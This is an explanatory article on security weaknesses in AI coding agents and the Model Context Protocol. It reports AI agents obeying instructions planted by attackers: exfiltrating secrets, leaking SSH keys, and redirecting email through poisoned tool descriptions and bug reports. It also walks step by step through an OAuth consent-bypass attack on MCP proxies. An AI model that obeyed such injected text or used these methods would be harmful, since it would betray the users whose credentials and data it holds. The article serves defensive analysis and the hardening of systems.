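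- The agent could still fetch pages from about 98 pre-approved sites. On one of them, anyone can publish files and see how often others download them. Meged set up 64 repositories there, one for each possible character, and had the agent fetch the one that matched each character of the secret. The public download counts revealed the rest.

Anthropic issued three patches in about three months. The first two blocked particular ways of reading or sending the secrets, but the agent still had access to the secrets, so Meged needed only one new method each time.

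Google had tried to remove the secrets by having its tool start the agent in a process without them, but the parent process still held them and the agent could read them there. Removing a secret from one place achieves little if the agent has the right to read it in another. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* gives the flaw a severity score of 10.0, the maximum on the standard scale. Google responded by redesigning how the tool decides what to trust.

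OpenAI had split the handling of a stranger's report between two agents. The first read the report and was supposed to have no tools, while the second had a GitHub token for labelling it. But the agents shared a folder, and if the first left an AGENTS.md file there, the second would load it as instructions. The first agent's authority therefore included anything it could get the second to do. OpenAI now gives each agent a separate copy of the project.

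*Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) describes all three cases as failures in handing over trust, in which one component treats something as safe and another acts on that judgement. That description fits OpenAI's case well, but Google's seems simpler, since the agent could read secrets it didn't need.

The vendors have released fixes, but Novee Security found similar configurations in more than 100 public repositories. The company didn't necessarily show that an attack would succeed in each of them.

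A similar setup put the releases of Cline, a coding agent that runs in code editors, at risk. From 21 December 2025 to 9 February 2026, Cline's maintainers used an AI agent to sort GitHub issues. The agent had broad privileges, although sorting issues mostly requires reading and labelling them. *Clinejection*, an account by the researcher who analysed the flaw, explains that anyone with a GitHub account could have steered the agent through an issue. The attacker could then have tampered with a cache of reusable files to reach the separate jobs that published Cline, stolen their credentials, and used them to send malware to millions of developers.

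Kapner advises plugin maintainers to give build server jobs read-only rights unless they need more, and to publish with short-lived tokens tied to one repository and one workflow. This would reduce the risk by leaving no permanent key to steal, although an attacker who controls the publishing job could still publish.

### How much should an agent inherit?

The main argument for inheritance is that an agent is useful because it can do what its user can. Suppose the programmer asks why an app works on one machine and crashes on another. The agent may have to compare two projects, download a library and sign in to a test server, and nobody could list those steps in advance. Each missing right would interrupt the task or make it fail. Even Weizman, who is critical of the vendors, told Help Net Security that coding tools are unusable in a project the user hasn't trusted, "so everyone just hits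 'Trust'".

But this argument is about the agent and doesn't justify giving the same rights to every integration. The programmer may not know in advance what the agent will need, but a linter needs roughly the same things every day, so its author could list them once.

The argument is weaker still on a build server, where the agent isn't acting for a user. The team chooses the agent's job and can work out which rights it needs. If an agent that labels issues can reach the publishing keys, the team is taking a large risk for almost no benefit.

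Inheriting the user's rights is easiest to defend for agents that work in the user's own browser, because people want them to act on sites where they are already signed in, but it is also risky there. Browsers have followed the same-origin policy since 1995. According to the University of Washington's account of a study of these agents, the policy keeps an unsafe site in one tab away from a bank account in another. An agent that can read both tabs can carry information between them.

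AI Central's *Open Sesame!* concludes that approval prompts can't restore this isolation, because vendors removed it to make the agents work. It cites a patch that Anthropic released for its Chrome extension in May 2026, which researchers at the security company LayerX bypassed within three hours. That is a good reason to doubt the prompts, but the agent may not need access to every account. To book a train, it might need only the railway's site and the user's calendar. If the user were willing to set up a separate browser profile signed in to only those two, the agent couldn't reach their bank account.

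Least privilege can't remove the rights a task requires. An email integration must be able to send email to answer messages, and a linter that can correct the code in one folder can also damage it. An attacker who steers the agent can misuse those rights without exceeding any limit.

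## The confused deputy, from a 1970s compiler to AI agents

Security researchers call a program a confused deputy when someone with fewer rights induces it to misuse rights it holds for another purpose. It is a deputy because it acts for other people, and confused about whose rights it should be using. The term comes from an incident at a computing company in about 1977 involving a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run.

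### Hardy's compiler

Tymshare sold time on large shared computers. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy tells the story of a customer who destroyed the company's billing records just by running the compiler and giving it a file name. Hardy calls it "nearly true" because he changed some inessential details.

The compiler was in a directory called SYSX. Customers could name a file to receive debugging information. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and wrote them to a file called STAT in SYSX. To allow this, Tymshare gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory.

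The billing records were also in SYSX, in a file called BILL. A customer who had learned the name entered it as the file to receive debugging information. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which checked the compiler's rights, found the license and opened the file. The debugging information overwrote the billing records.

Several fixes suggest themselves, and Hardy finds a problem with each:

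| Possible fix | Hardy's objection |
|---|---|
| The compiler refuses file names in other directories | Customers find it useful to send output to other directories |
| It refuses names in SYSX | The name SYSX didn't exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some people may legitimately write there |
| It refuses the name BILL | SYSX holds other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler for each new one |
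| Tymshare reviews the compiler before granting the license | Reviewers would have to examine every situation in which it writes a file, and it still isn't clear what they should change |
| The operating system gets more detailed rules for opening files | Each new permission opened holes in programs that had been secure, and each new restriction broke legitimate ones |

By the time Hardy last wrote those rules down, they needed fourteen ANDs and ORs.

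A new system call fixed this case by letting a program "switch hats", or choose which of its two sets of rights to use. The compiler could then open the debugging file with the customer's rights, so a request for BILL would fail. But some programs soon needed more than two sets of rights, and some rights covered things other than files. Hardy saw no obvious way to generalise the idea.

Hardy argues that the compiler "serves two masters". It gets some rights from the customer who runs it and others from the license, and it has no way to keep them apart. When Tymshare granted the license, the code that wrote the debugging file became incorrect, although nobody had changed it.

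If the compiler's license had covered only STAT, which it had to write to in order to do its job, the billing records would have survived. But a customer could still have named STAT and wiped out the statistics.

### Joining the name to the right

Hardy's solution is the capability, an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and grants the right to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for STAT, and the customer would pass it another for the debugging file. The compiler would then use the matching capability to write each kind of output. The customer has no capability for BILL, so they could not pass one to the compiler.

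Unix file descriptors are close to this. A file descriptor is a number that stands for a file a program already has open, so a program can't get at a new file by guessing a number. In a version of the story in *The Confused Deputy*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, a separate launcher with few rights of its own opens the debugging file and passes the descriptor to the compiler.

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) gives the general principle as "no designation without authority". At Tymshare, the name of the file came from the customer and the right to write to it came from the license, and the two were combined only when the compiler asked for the file. If a name always comes with the right to use what it names, nobody can get a deputy to use something they have no right to.

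Miller and colleagues don't claim that this makes every deputy safe. They compare rights to keys. Someone who tries every key on the ring until the door opens can still be fooled, even though each key is distinct. A program has to keep track of what each right is for, and no security model can stop people from writing programs that don't do this.

### A four-part test

Hardy tells a story and doesn't give a formal definition. The following test is a reconstruction from the story. A program is a confused deputy if:

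1. it holds rights from at least two sources;
2. the person making the request lacks the right that the program uses;
3. that person chooses the target;
4. nothing records whose right the program is using.

Definitions that omit the condition about the target include too many cases. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) says a confused deputy occurs whenever a user's request leads a program to use a right that the program has and the user lacks. Hardy's compiler met that definition on every run, because it updated the statistics file, as Tymshare intended. The compiler's own code chose that file, STAT, as the target, whereas the customer chose BILL.

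Stack Overflow's *AI agents expose the security checks you never actually wrote* (2026) discusses a recent case that fits the test well, an AI support assistant at Meta that could reset Instagram passwords. People asked it for access to accounts that weren't theirs, and it used its own rights to help them. The account name played the same part as BILL did at Tymshare. Meta's system checked the requester's location, but a VPN defeated the check by making the connection appear to come from somewhere else. Meta has since disabled the tool.

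### Which part of an agent is the deputy?

With the programmer's coding agent, it is harder to say which component is the deputy. Suppose a stranger files a bug report that tells any AI assistant reading it to email the project's configuration file to a certain address. The programmer asks for a summary of the open reports, and the agent sends the file.

The model holds no rights, so it does not meet the first condition for being a confused deputy. The mistake still happens in the model, and David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends treating it as an "inherently confusable deputy".

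Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) argue in *Authority Is Not a String* that the problem arises because the host has the user's privileges, but the model picks the names of the resources on which the host uses them. Mellafe Zuvic (2026) similarly treats the model as an untrusted parser in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, and argues that the software executing its calls becomes a confused deputy if it checks only that the tool exists and that the arguments have the right format.

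Three of the four conditions clearly hold for the host. The stranger can't read the programmer's files or send the programmer's email, the stranger chose the file and the address, and the tool call doesn't show that it originated in a bug report. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* notes that an MCP client has no way to limit a request that came from the email server to email tools.

The requirement of two sources fits less well. Nearly all of the host's rights come from the programmer, and the stranger contributes none, whereas Hardy's customer had some. In principle this makes the correct outcome simple. A stranger's request should run with the stranger's rights, and on the programmer's laptop the stranger has none. David C reports a similar rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, in which a model that processes information from some party should have its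 privileges drop to that party's. This is Hardy's hat switch, except that the surrounding system operates it. Under a strict version, the agent could no longer send any email after reading a public bug report, even email the programmer had asked for.

Whether an MCP server is a confused deputy depends on whose rights it uses. A linter that runs under the programmer's account can do only what the host could do itself, so a host that calls it already has the rights it needs. It's different if a whole company shares one server that reads the personnel database through its own account. An employee who asks that server for a colleague's salary may get it, in which case all four conditions hold.

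Such a server often lacks the information to refuse. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, reviewed the access controls that Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer for agents in their clouds. They found that the service at the far end sees the agent's identity but not what the human behind it was entitled to delegate. In Quarkslab's *Agentic AI the confused deputy problem*, a medical assistant reveals other patients' records for a related reason, namely that its tools blindly trust the model. (Servers that hold sign-in tokens for many users can go wrong in further ways.)

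Calling the whole agent the deputy is reasonable, but a check has to go in whichever component holds the rights, the host or the server.

### Similar failures with different causes

Hardy mentions the Trojan horse as a companion problem. A program gets the rights of whoever runs it, and a Trojan horse is written to abuse those rights. An MCP server that secretly copies SSH keys is one example. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical one, a shopping tool that redirects an order to the attacker's address and returns a false confirmation. Vetting authors can keep out Trojan horses, but a confused deputy's author means no harm. Vetting would not have caught the problem in Tymshare's compiler, which contained nothing malicious.

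A linter that can read SSH keys has excessive permissions even if nobody ever misuses them. Excessive permissions make a confused deputy more dangerous, as the compiler's license for all of SYSX did, but STAT would have been at risk even if the compiler had held only the permissions it needed.

Prompt injection is one way to confuse a deputy, but it wasn't needed at Meta, where people could simply ask. It can also succeed against a system that isn't a deputy. A chatbot with no tools may be tricked into giving a bad answer, but it has no permissions that could be misused.

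Researchers don't agree on how the two terms relate. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) defines a confused deputy as an agent that injected content has manipulated. Siu and colleagues reserve the term for cases in which a signed-in user gets an agent to reach something the user isn't allowed to access, and they would class the malicious bug report as indirect prompt injection. The distinction matters in practice because the host can guard against the cases Siu and colleagues describe by checking the user's permissions before it acts. The same check would do nothing about the bug report, because the programmer is allowed to read the configuration file and to send email.

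An agent can also misuse its rights without anyone prompting it to. In another example from Siu and colleagues, a user asks a cooking assistant for recipes, and it looks through the user's medical records for dietary restrictions. This may be a serious breach of privacy, but the assistant is not a confused deputy, because the request did not come from someone with fewer rights than it has.

Some attacks are hard to classify. Willison (2026) discussed one in which the model never followed an instruction from a malicious website. After a reader pointed this out, he agreed that it wasn't a classic prompt injection and called it a "confused environment attack".

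### The argument, premise by premise

The case for calling agents confused deputies can be set out like this:

- **Reading:** Agents read text by people who have fewer rights than the agent.
- **Steering:** Such text can change which tool calls the model generates, including their targets.
- **Execution:** The host executes those calls with the user's rights, without checking whose request led to them.
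- **Conclusion:** People with few rights can therefore get agents to misuse rights that the agents hold for their users.

The premise that an agent reads material from people other than its user could fail for an agent that works only on what its user wrote. Few coding agents work that way, because most projects include other people's libraries.

The evidence for steering comes from experiments. Bouras and colleagues hid instructions in places such as README files and test output, then had a coding agent repair Python programs. The agent carried out the hidden instruction in 33 to 47 of 75 runs under each of three conventional ways of setting its permissions.

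Results also differ widely between models. In June 2026, Mellafe Zuvic reported tests of 27 models using injected text that presented a forbidden action as necessary for the user's task. The 12 cheaper models attempted the action in 60% of trials on average, and the 15 flagship models in 19%. GPT-4o mini attempted it every time, and a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro never did. These figures measure how often models generated a bad call in a sandbox, not how often harm follows. A score of zero on one set of attacks doesn't show that a model would withstand others.

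For the execution premise, Mellafe Zuvic audited three widely used toolkits for building agents: LangChain with LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's payments toolkit. All three let a developer decide which tools an agent gets. The paper calls this "capability gating", which has little to do with Hardy's capabilities. By default, none checks whether a particular call, with its particular values, is allowed. In a demonstration with a simulated shop, a prepared model output contained a call to redirect the shop's payouts to an attacker's account, and LangChain's standard code made the change.

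Developers can add the missing check, however, because the execution premise only describes how people currently build agents. David C claims that the risk can be mitigated for a classical confused deputy but not for a language model. His claim concerns steering, and he is probably right about that. But a confusable model doesn't make every agent built on it a confused deputy, because that also depends on the execution premise. David C's advice is consistent with this, since he tells designers to rely mainly on safeguards outside the model that constrain what the system can do.

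### Copying a name and interpreting a text

The most important difference between the two cases is that Hardy's compiler copied a name, while a model chooses its targets by interpreting text. In a malicious bug report, a stranger might ask the assistant to reply with whatever settings would help reproduce the crash, without naming a file. The model might then pick a configuration file that contains a password. It is debatable whether the stranger chose that target.

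The agent can still count as a confused deputy, because the condition about the target, which fits Hardy's story, is arguably too narrow for agents. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) gives a formal definition that doesn't depend on naming. A program is free of such attacks if, for every sensitive location, either the attacker can't affect what ends up there or the attacker could have written the same thing there directly.

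Influence over a choice is enough to violate this definition. In one of the paper's examples, a program writes either 41 or 42 to a location that the attacker can't write to. The attacker controls a true-or-false value that determines which number the program writes, and so decides the result without naming anything. The vague bug report works in much the same way, although the attacker's influence over a model is less certain.

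A customer who compiles a program affects the statistics file, which would otherwise count as an attack under the definition. Rajani and colleagues therefore include what they call endorsement, which lets programmers mark certain steps as deliberate exceptions.

The difference between copying and interpreting matters more for the remedy. One part of Hardy's compiler wrote statistics and another wrote debugging information, so its programmers knew whose rights each part should use. They lacked only a way to tell the operating system, which the hat switch provided. A field stating on whose behalf the agent is acting would be easy to add to every tool call, but the model would have to fill it in, and the text that led it to make the wrong call could also lead it to enter the wrong name. Mellafe Zuvic raises this objection to any design in which a model sets the limits of its own calls, describing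 such designs as circular.

### What capabilities leave open

Suppose a customer emails the programmer to ask what a product costs, and the programmer tells an agent to answer using a private price list. The host gives the agent two capabilities, one for reading the price list and one for sending email. (The host would keep the capabilities itself and let the model refer to them by label.)

If the customer hides a request for the programmer's SSH keys in the email, the attack fails because the agent has no capability for them. An agent that can open any file by name could leak them. But if the hidden request is for the complete price list, the agent has every right it needs to send it. A narrower capability that allows email only to this customer would keep the list from third parties, but not from the customer, who is the attacker here.

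Capabilities therefore can't do everything that some of their advocates say. According to the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Delegated Authority Evaluations v1.0 Preview*, combining designation and authorization removes the possibility of confused deputies. Surapani and colleagues write that under a strict capability discipline the confused deputy "cannot arise". Yet they point out that an agent can read a sensitive file and then send an email if neither step is forbidden on its own. Both claims hold for attacks like the one at Tymshare, in which the requester names something they have no right to use.

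Rajani and colleagues proved, for a small programming language, that capabilities stop every confused deputy attack if the privileged program never holds a reference to anything that the attacker wants to alter but can't alter directly. Their proof covers writing, not reading, but sending a message in the programmer's name can be seen as a kind of writing. To meet the condition, the agent would have to give up its ability to send email, and then it couldn't answer the customer.

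Later work on agents describes the same limit. *Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) says that capabilities solve the classical confused deputy problem, in which one request leads to one action, but that a problem remains when a program holds several unrelated rights over many steps. Bouras and colleagues, who built a capability-based permission system for coding agents, acknowledge that a permitted read followed by a permitted write can still move data.

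Rajani and colleagues propose tracking provenance instead. The system labels each value with the least trusted source that has influenced it, and blocks writes to places that the label doesn't permit. They prove that the full version prevents every confused deputy attack in their language, even without the restrictions that capabilities need.

Provenance tracking would block both the stolen price list and the honest answer to the price inquiry, because the customer's email influenced both. The programmer would need an exception of the kind that Rajani and colleagues allow. In their example, a compiler bills customers according to the program they submit, so customers must have some influence on the billing records. That exception is easy to write because a fixed formula turns the program into a number. An exception for the agent would have to specify which prices this customer may learn,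 and something other than the model would have to check each reply, because the model can word it in any way.

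## Tokens, consent and the server as a confused deputy

The Model Context Protocol's security guidance uses the term "confused deputy" for an attack on remote servers that happens while a user signs in, before the agent has called any tool. Ordinary software, rather than a language model, handles every step, so developers can fix the vulnerability completely, which they can't yet do for prompt injection. Many haven't fixed it, partly because the sign-in process is more complicated than it looks.

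### The parts of an OAuth sign-in

Suppose the programmer connects the coding tool to a remote MCP server for the bug tracker. In OAuth's terms, the coding tool is the client, the application that wants access. The authorization server is the sign-in service that asks the user for permission and issues tokens. A post on client registration by Model Context Protocol's maintainers describes the exchange in five steps:

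1. The client opens the user's browser at the authorization server. The link contains a client ID, which identifies the application, and a redirect address, to which the browser should return.
2. The authorization server shows a consent screen with the application's name.
3. If the user agrees, the authorization server sends the browser to the redirect address with an authorization code, a short string that should work only once.
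4. The client contacts the authorization server directly and exchanges the code for an access token.
5. The client includes the token in each request to the MCP server.

Besides its scopes, the token should name an audience, the one service meant to accept it.

Whoever receives the code may be able to exchange it for a token, so the redirect address matters. PKCE makes an intercepted code harder to use. The client creates a new secret for each sign-in, sends only a hash of it in step 1, and reveals the secret in step 4, so someone who has only the code can't complete the exchange. But PKCE protects whichever client started the sign-in, even if that client belongs to an attacker.

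### Why the server sits in the middle

Developers have traditionally registered an application by hand with each service it connects to. MCP users can point a client at any server, so its developer can't register it with every authorization server in advance. Dynamic client registration instead lets a program register itself with a single request.

Few established services allow open client registration, because it attracts spam and phishing. Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* reports that 27 of the 660 authorization endpoints tested (4%) supported it.

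Many developers therefore build a proxy, an MCP server that stands between the clients and an existing service. The proxy runs its own authorization server, where any client can register. The proxy's operator has also manually obtained one client ID for it from the service's authorization server. Each connection then involves two sign-ins, one inside the other. The service issues a token to the proxy, which issues a different token to the client.

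The arrangement is common. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, found that 81 of the 119 servers they tested acted as a client of another service. All clients of such a proxy appear to that service as one application, such as `mcp-proxy`.

### The attack, step by step

According to Model Context Protocol's guidance, the attack requires all four of these conditions:

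- **Fixed ID:** The proxy uses one client ID with the service for all its clients.
- **Free registration:** Anyone can register a client with the proxy.
- **Remembered consent:** The service's authorization server stores a cookie in the user's browser after the first approval and doesn't ask again.
- **No consent per client:** The proxy doesn't ask the user about each new client before it contacts the service.

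If the programmer's bug tracker meets all four, an attacker can proceed like this:

1. The programmer connects the coding tool through the proxy and approves `mcp-proxy` on the tracker's consent screen. The tracker stores its cookie.
2. The attacker registers a client with the proxy and gives a redirect address on the attacker's own website.
3. The attacker sends the programmer a link that starts a sign-in for this client.
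4. The programmer clicks. The browser arrives at the tracker's authorization server with a request from `mcp-proxy`. The server finds the cookie and skips the consent screen.
5. The tracker sends its code to the proxy, which exchanges it for a tracker token.
6. The proxy creates a code of its own for the client that started the sign-in, and sends the browser to the attacker's website with it.
7. The attacker exchanges that code for an MCP token and uses the proxy's tools as the programmer.

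The programmer has clicked one link and answered no questions. PKCE doesn't help, because the attacker's client started the sign-in and holds the secret.

This case fits the four-part test for a confused deputy well. The proxy holds its own registration with the tracker and rights from each of its users. The attacker has no right to the programmer's account but chooses where the code goes, and nothing records which client the programmer meant to approve. Like Hardy's compiler, the proxy copies the target without interpreting it, so a simple record of which clients each user has approved is enough to stop the attack.

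### What the required protections remove

Removing any one of the four conditions would stop the attack. All five protections the guidance requires target the same condition, the lack of per-client consent. The first requires consent for each client, and the other four prevent attackers from bypassing the new consent page.

| Required protection | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| A record of the clients each user has approved, which the proxy checks before contacting the service | The attack above |
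| A consent page with the client's name, the scopes and the redirect address, which other sites can't embed or forge | The user approves a stranger's client without noticing |
| A consent cookie that the proxy signs and ties to one client | Approval of one client counts for another |
| An exact match between the redirect address in a request and the registered one | An attacker uses an approved client's ID with a different address |
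| A random, single-use value, called `state`, that ties the approval to the browser that finishes the sign-in | The attacker approves the client and the victim finishes the sign-in |

The other three conditions remain. The proxy needs its fixed ID because the service won't register each client. The service controls the cookie, and remembering consent is reasonable when each client ID identifies one application. Free registration is easier to restrict. Obsidian Security saw some proxies accept only certain redirect addresses, such as those on the user's own computer, so the attacker has nowhere to receive the code.

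### When the attacker gives the consent

A proxy can show a good consent page and still be vulnerable without the `state` value. Square, a payments company, had such a page on its MCP server. Obsidian Security's researchers registered a client and approved it themselves, then stopped the browser before it moved on to Square's authorization server and copied the address it was about to open. If a victim who already used the MCP server opened that address, they would not see the consent page. Square's authorization server recognised the fixed ID and showed no prompt, and the authorization code went to the researchers. With it they could call Square's services as the victim, including those that return transactions and bank account details.

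Square's team responded by restricting redirect addresses, but only for newly registered clients, so any client an attacker had registered earlier still worked. The vendors in Obsidian Security's study had fixed their flaws by late September 2025.

FastMCP, a widely used library for building MCP servers, had both versions of the problem. GitLab's *GHSA-c2jp-c369-7pvx* (2025) describes an account takeover flaw in servers that used sign-in services without dynamic registration, such as Microsoft's Entra ID. FastMCP's developers fixed it in version 2.13.0. Five months later, *CVE-2026-27124* (2026), from the Dutch cyber security centre NCSC-NL, described the subtler version. The library asked for consent but didn't check that the browser returning from GitHub was the one in which the user had consented. Version 3.2.0 added the check.

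The usual check places a cookie in the browser that gives consent. The victim's browser has no such cookie, so the sign-in fails. Obsidian Security found that an attacker who controls a neighbouring subdomain can get around this check too, by planting their own cookie in the victim's browser. The researchers showed this against the website builder Wix by simulating a hijacked subdomain on their own machine. A cookie whose name starts with `__Host-` prevents this attack, because browsers don't let one subdomain set such a cookie for another.

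### How common the flaws are

Zhou and colleagues found at least one sign-in flaw in every one of the 119 servers they tested. In 114 of them, anyone could register a client with any redirect address, and in 72 the consent page didn't show where the authorization code would go. The researchers tested only servers that offered dynamic registration, and they had to leave out 316 that companies had put behind strict access controls, which may be better protected. To take over an account through open registration, an attacker still needs the victim to follow a link and, if the proxy works properly, approve an unfamiliar client. Even so, some of the flaws were serious enough to receive nine entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, seven of them for open registration.

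Of the 7,973 live remote servers the same researchers found, about 41% offered their tools to anyone, without a sign-in. Most of those they sampled looked like tests or demonstrations, but one gave access to more than 5,000 customer records from a company's internal system.

### Why a token must name its audience

A token can also cause harm even when the sign-in worked correctly. Suppose the programmer's employer has two MCP servers, one for payroll and one run by a small outside firm for ordering lunch. Both accept tokens from the company's authorization server, and both have a scope called `read`.

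Once the programmer connects to the lunch server, the coding tool sends it a token with every request. If the token doesn't specify an audience, the lunch firm, or anyone who breaks into its server, can present the same token to the payroll server. The signature is genuine, the token hasn't expired, and the programmer is entitled to see their own salary, so the payroll server returns the salary.

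A token with an audience might contain this:

```json
{
  "sub": "dana",
  "aud": "https://lunch.example.com/mcp",
  "scope": "read"
}
```

The payroll server compares the token's `aud` claim with its own address, finds a mismatch and rejects the request. The lunch firm can still misuse the token, but only at the lunch server.

To tie a token to one MCP server, the client must name that server in the `resource` field of its request, the authorization server must write the server's address into the token, and the MCP server must check it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires clients and MCP servers to do their parts, but notes that the benefit depends on whether the authorization server supports the feature.

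According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-69196* (2026), FastMCP's proxy ignored the `resource` field and issued every token for the same general address, taken from its configuration, so a token meant for one MCP server could work at another. The developers fixed this in version 2.14.2.

### Token passthrough

In token passthrough, an MCP server accepts a token that an authorization server issued for another service and forwards it unchanged to that service. For example, the coding tool might get a token directly from the bug tracker and send it to the MCP server, which passes it back to the bug tracker. Passthrough is easy to build because the MCP server needs no sign-in of its own. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) forbids it with the rule that servers "MUST NOT accept or transit any other tokens" than those meant for them.

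Passthrough causes trouble even if everyone is honest, and it doesn't require the malicious link or remembered cookie used in the proxy attack. Suppose 400 bug reports disappear overnight and the tracker company investigates. If the MCP server forwarded the coding tool's token, the tracker's log may show the coding tool deleting the reports, with no sign that an MCP server was involved. The MCP server's own log may not help either, because the token may be a string that only the tracker can interpret.

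| | Server forwards the client's token | Server has its own token for the tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Tracker's log | May name the coding tool and omit the MCP server | Can name the MCP server |
| MCP server's log | May not identify the client | Can name the coding tool |

With separate tokens, neither log contains the whole story, but an investigator can combine the two.

Passthrough also weakens other controls. If the MCP server limits how many reports a client can delete per hour, a client that holds the tracker's token can avoid that limit by calling the tracker directly. Obsidian Security found a case in which the MCP token contained the user's access key for the service behind it. An attacker who obtained the token through the proxy attack could bypass the MCP server and do anything the key allowed.

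### What the specification changed

The rules on audiences predate the 2026 revision. According to Zhou and colleagues, MCP began in November 2024 with no required authentication for remote servers. It adopted OAuth 2.1 in March 2025 and made the `resource` field and the audience check mandatory in June 2025. The November 2025 revision made metadata documents the preferred way to register clients, and the maintainers added guidance on the proxy attack. Developers had to follow four sets of rules in about a year, and the researchers think this may explain some of the flaws.

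The revision of 28 July 2026 added issuer checks to guard against a different attack, the mix-up, in which a client sends a code to the wrong authorization server. Duende Software (2026), which makes sign-in software, describes the attack. The programmer connects to a malicious MCP server, which directs the coding tool to the attacker's authorization server. That server forwards the browser to the tracker's genuine sign-in page. The programmer signs in and approves access, and the tracker returns a code to the coding tool. Because the tool began this sign-in with the attacker's server, it sends the code there.

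As a defence, each authorization server puts its own address in the `iss` (issuer) field of its reply. The client records the expected issuer before opening the browser, and stops if the reply contains a different one. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes this as a remedy that takes little effort for an attack that is more common in MCP because one client connects to many servers. In *SEP-2468*, the proposal for the change, Lauber (2026) considered giving each issuer a separate redirect address instead. That doesn't work with metadata documents, which are static and can't list every issuer a client might use.

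The issuer check still has a gap. Clients must compare the field if it is present, but authorization servers are only encouraged to send it. If a server neither sends the field nor advertises support for it, the client proceeds without the check. The maintainers expect to make the field mandatory in a later revision.

An MCP server specifies which authorization server a client should use, and it can later specify a different one. Clients must now also store the credentials they receive at registration under the name of the issuer that supplied them, and never present them to another issuer.

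The revision also deprecated dynamic registration in favour of Client ID Metadata Documents. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) makes the client ID a web address, such as `https://app.example.com/oauth/client-metadata.json`. The authorization server downloads a document from that address listing the application's name and permitted redirect addresses. An attacker can copy the ID but can't add a redirect address without controlling the website.

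Metadata documents don't prevent two kinds of impersonation. An attacker can publish a document on their own site and call the application "Claude Desktop", so the consent page has to show the domain as well as the name. Desktop applications usually receive their codes at `localhost`, an address on the user's own computer, where a malicious program can also listen. The maintainers acknowledge that metadata documents can't prevent this on their own. The documents also create a new risk, because the authorization server downloads them from addresses that strangers choose, and such an address might point to a machine inside the server's own network.

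Because anyone can publish a metadata document, a proxy that accepts them still has to ask for consent for each client. The documents would help more if services like the bug tracker accepted them at their own authorization servers. These services could then recognise each client directly, and nobody would need a proxy with a fixed ID. Obsidian Security expects this to happen, but only 3 of the 78 MCP authorization servers it tested supported the documents. In November, the underlying standard was still a draft at the IETF (2026), the body that standardises internet protocols. The project's new policy keeps deprecated features for at least twelve months, so dynamic registration will remain until at least July 2027.

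The revision also removed protocol sessions. Previously, a server could give a client a session ID, which the client then sent with each request. The guidance prohibited servers from treating this ID as proof of identity. If a server did, anyone who obtained or guessed an ID could act as its owner.

Some servers still have to remember things between requests, such as the contents of a shopping basket. They now return a handle, such as a basket number, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. A server that accepts a handle from anyone recreates the old flaw, which Model Context Protocol's guidance now calls state handle hijacking. The remedy is to store each handle with the user's identity from the verified token. This matters especially because the handle, unlike a session ID, passes through the model's context, where a prompt injection could get the model to reveal it.

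### What a valid token can't prove

These rules don't cover every server. Authorization remains optional in MCP, and local servers don't use this process but take their credentials from the environment in which they start.

Even when a server follows every rule, a valid token shows at most which client is calling, for which user and with which scopes. Suppose a malicious bug report gets the agent to close every other bug report, using a token that includes `bugs:write`. The token has the correct issuer and audience, so the server has no grounds to refuse.

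*MCP Auth vs Tool-Call Authorization After the 2026-07-28 Spec*, a blog post from the authorization company Permit.io, argues that deciding whether each action should run requires policy checks beyond OAuth scopes. The company has an interest in saying so, but the point holds because the programmer consents once, when connecting the tracker, and the agent makes its calls later. If the programmer had asked the agent to close those reports, the server could have received identical requests.

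## Tool descriptions and skill files that the model obeys

Tool poisoning is prompt injection placed in a tool's description, parameter schema or other metadata. A malicious bug report has no effect until the agent reads it, but the text describing a tool reaches the model earlier, often at the start of a session, and the model can't use the tool without it.

The name comes from Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification*, which Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer published on 1 April 2025. They built an MCP server with a tool for adding two numbers and connected it to the code editor Cursor. The tool also took a free-text note. Its description said the tool would fail unless the note contained the editor's MCP settings file, which often holds credentials for other servers. The description also asked for the user's private SSH key. Cursor's agent read both files and sent their contents to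 the server. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but the confirmation window didn't show the key.

### From the server to the model

The host gathers the tool descriptions from all connected servers, and the model reads them together with the user's request before any tool has run. MCP sets no limit on the length or content of a description.

The host could check each description before passing it on. Many developers leave this part of the host to a framework, a library of ready-made code for building agents. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) traced the code of eleven popular frameworks and found that all of them pass descriptions on without validation. None checks for instructions, web addresses, encoded text or unusual length. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues,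 2026) tested seven finished applications in November 2025. Five accepted descriptions without any automatic check, and the other two, Cline and Gemini CLI, had partial checks.

### Which tool does the damage

A poisoned description can misuse its own tool or somebody else's. Suppose the hobbyist who runs the programmer's weather server rewrites its description:

| Form of attack | Demand in the weather tool's description | Call that does the damage |
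|---|---|---|
| Direct poisoning | Put the contents of a settings file in the place-name field | A call to the weather tool |
| Implicit poisoning | Read the SSH key before any work on project files | A call to the file server's tool |
| Shadowing | Send all email to a different address | A call to the email server's tool, with the wrong recipient |

In implicit poisoning, the agent never calls the poisoned tool. In shadowing, one server's text changes how the agent uses another server's tool. The two often coincide, as in the email example, where the weather tool never runs.

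Invariant Labs demonstrated shadowing by connecting the adding tool alongside a trusted email server. The adding tool's new description claimed that, for technical reasons, all email had to go to one address. Cursor's agent then sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had named someone else. The changed address appeared only in the arguments of the call.

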